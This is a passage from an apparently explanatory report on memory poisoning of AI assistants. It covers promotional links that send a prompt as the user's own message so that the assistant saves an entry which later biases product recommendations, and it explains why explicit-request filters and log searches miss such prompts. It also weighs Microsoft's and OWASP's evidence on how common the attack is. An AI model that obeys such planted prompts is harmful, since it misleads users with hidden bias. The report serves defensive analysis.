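This is harder to filter than text hidden in a document because the prompt arrives as the user's own message. A rule that allows a memory only when the user explicitly asks for one, such as the optimised rule that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, would let it through. A researcher searching chat logs for words like "remember" would also count it as a user request.

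The user may be able to stop the prompt before it runs. Microsoft writes in one place that the link fills in the assistant's input field and in another that the prompt runs automatically. If the assistant waits for the user to press send, the user can read the prompt first. Otherwise, the user's only consent is clicking a button that promised a summary. Any entry saved this way would normally apply to the user's whole account and could affect a product recommendation weeks later.

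Microsoft counted distinct prompts, so its figures don't measure how many people clicked on them or how many assistants saved anything. Its example of a successful write to memory uses a fictional website. Microsoft also says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot no longer worked. The review therefore supports the conclusion that dozens of companies were trying this technique, but justifying Microsoft's description of it as "already widespread" would require a comparison with the total number of such links.

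### How common memory poisoning is

OWASP lists Memory and Context Poisoning as category ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The listing reflects specialists' judgment that developers should plan for the risk, not how often poisoning occurs. The category co-lead who wrote about the Cisco case on OWASP's site belongs to the Cisco team, so OWASP's support for that case is not independent.

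*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports the view of the head of a threat intelligence team that, by November 2026, attackers did not yet seem to be using the technique broadly. Reports of real-world attempts are consistent with this view. Forever's software blocked the planted file, Claude refused the pull requests, and neither Microsoft nor VirusTotal documents a user harmed by a stored entry. But a successful attack would be hard to notice and so might go unreported, because a person who gets a biased recommendation has little reason to suspect a button they clicked a month earlier.

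A product can still be unsafe if no one has reported a flaw in it. Researchers choose products that are popular or easy to install, and a security company has a commercial reason to publish flaws that its own software can detect. A less popular assistant may have the same weakness without anyone looking for it.

Better figures are possible for the promotional links. Microsoft gives its customers a search that shows which of their staff clicked a link. An assistant's maker could also check how many of those clicks led to a saved memory.
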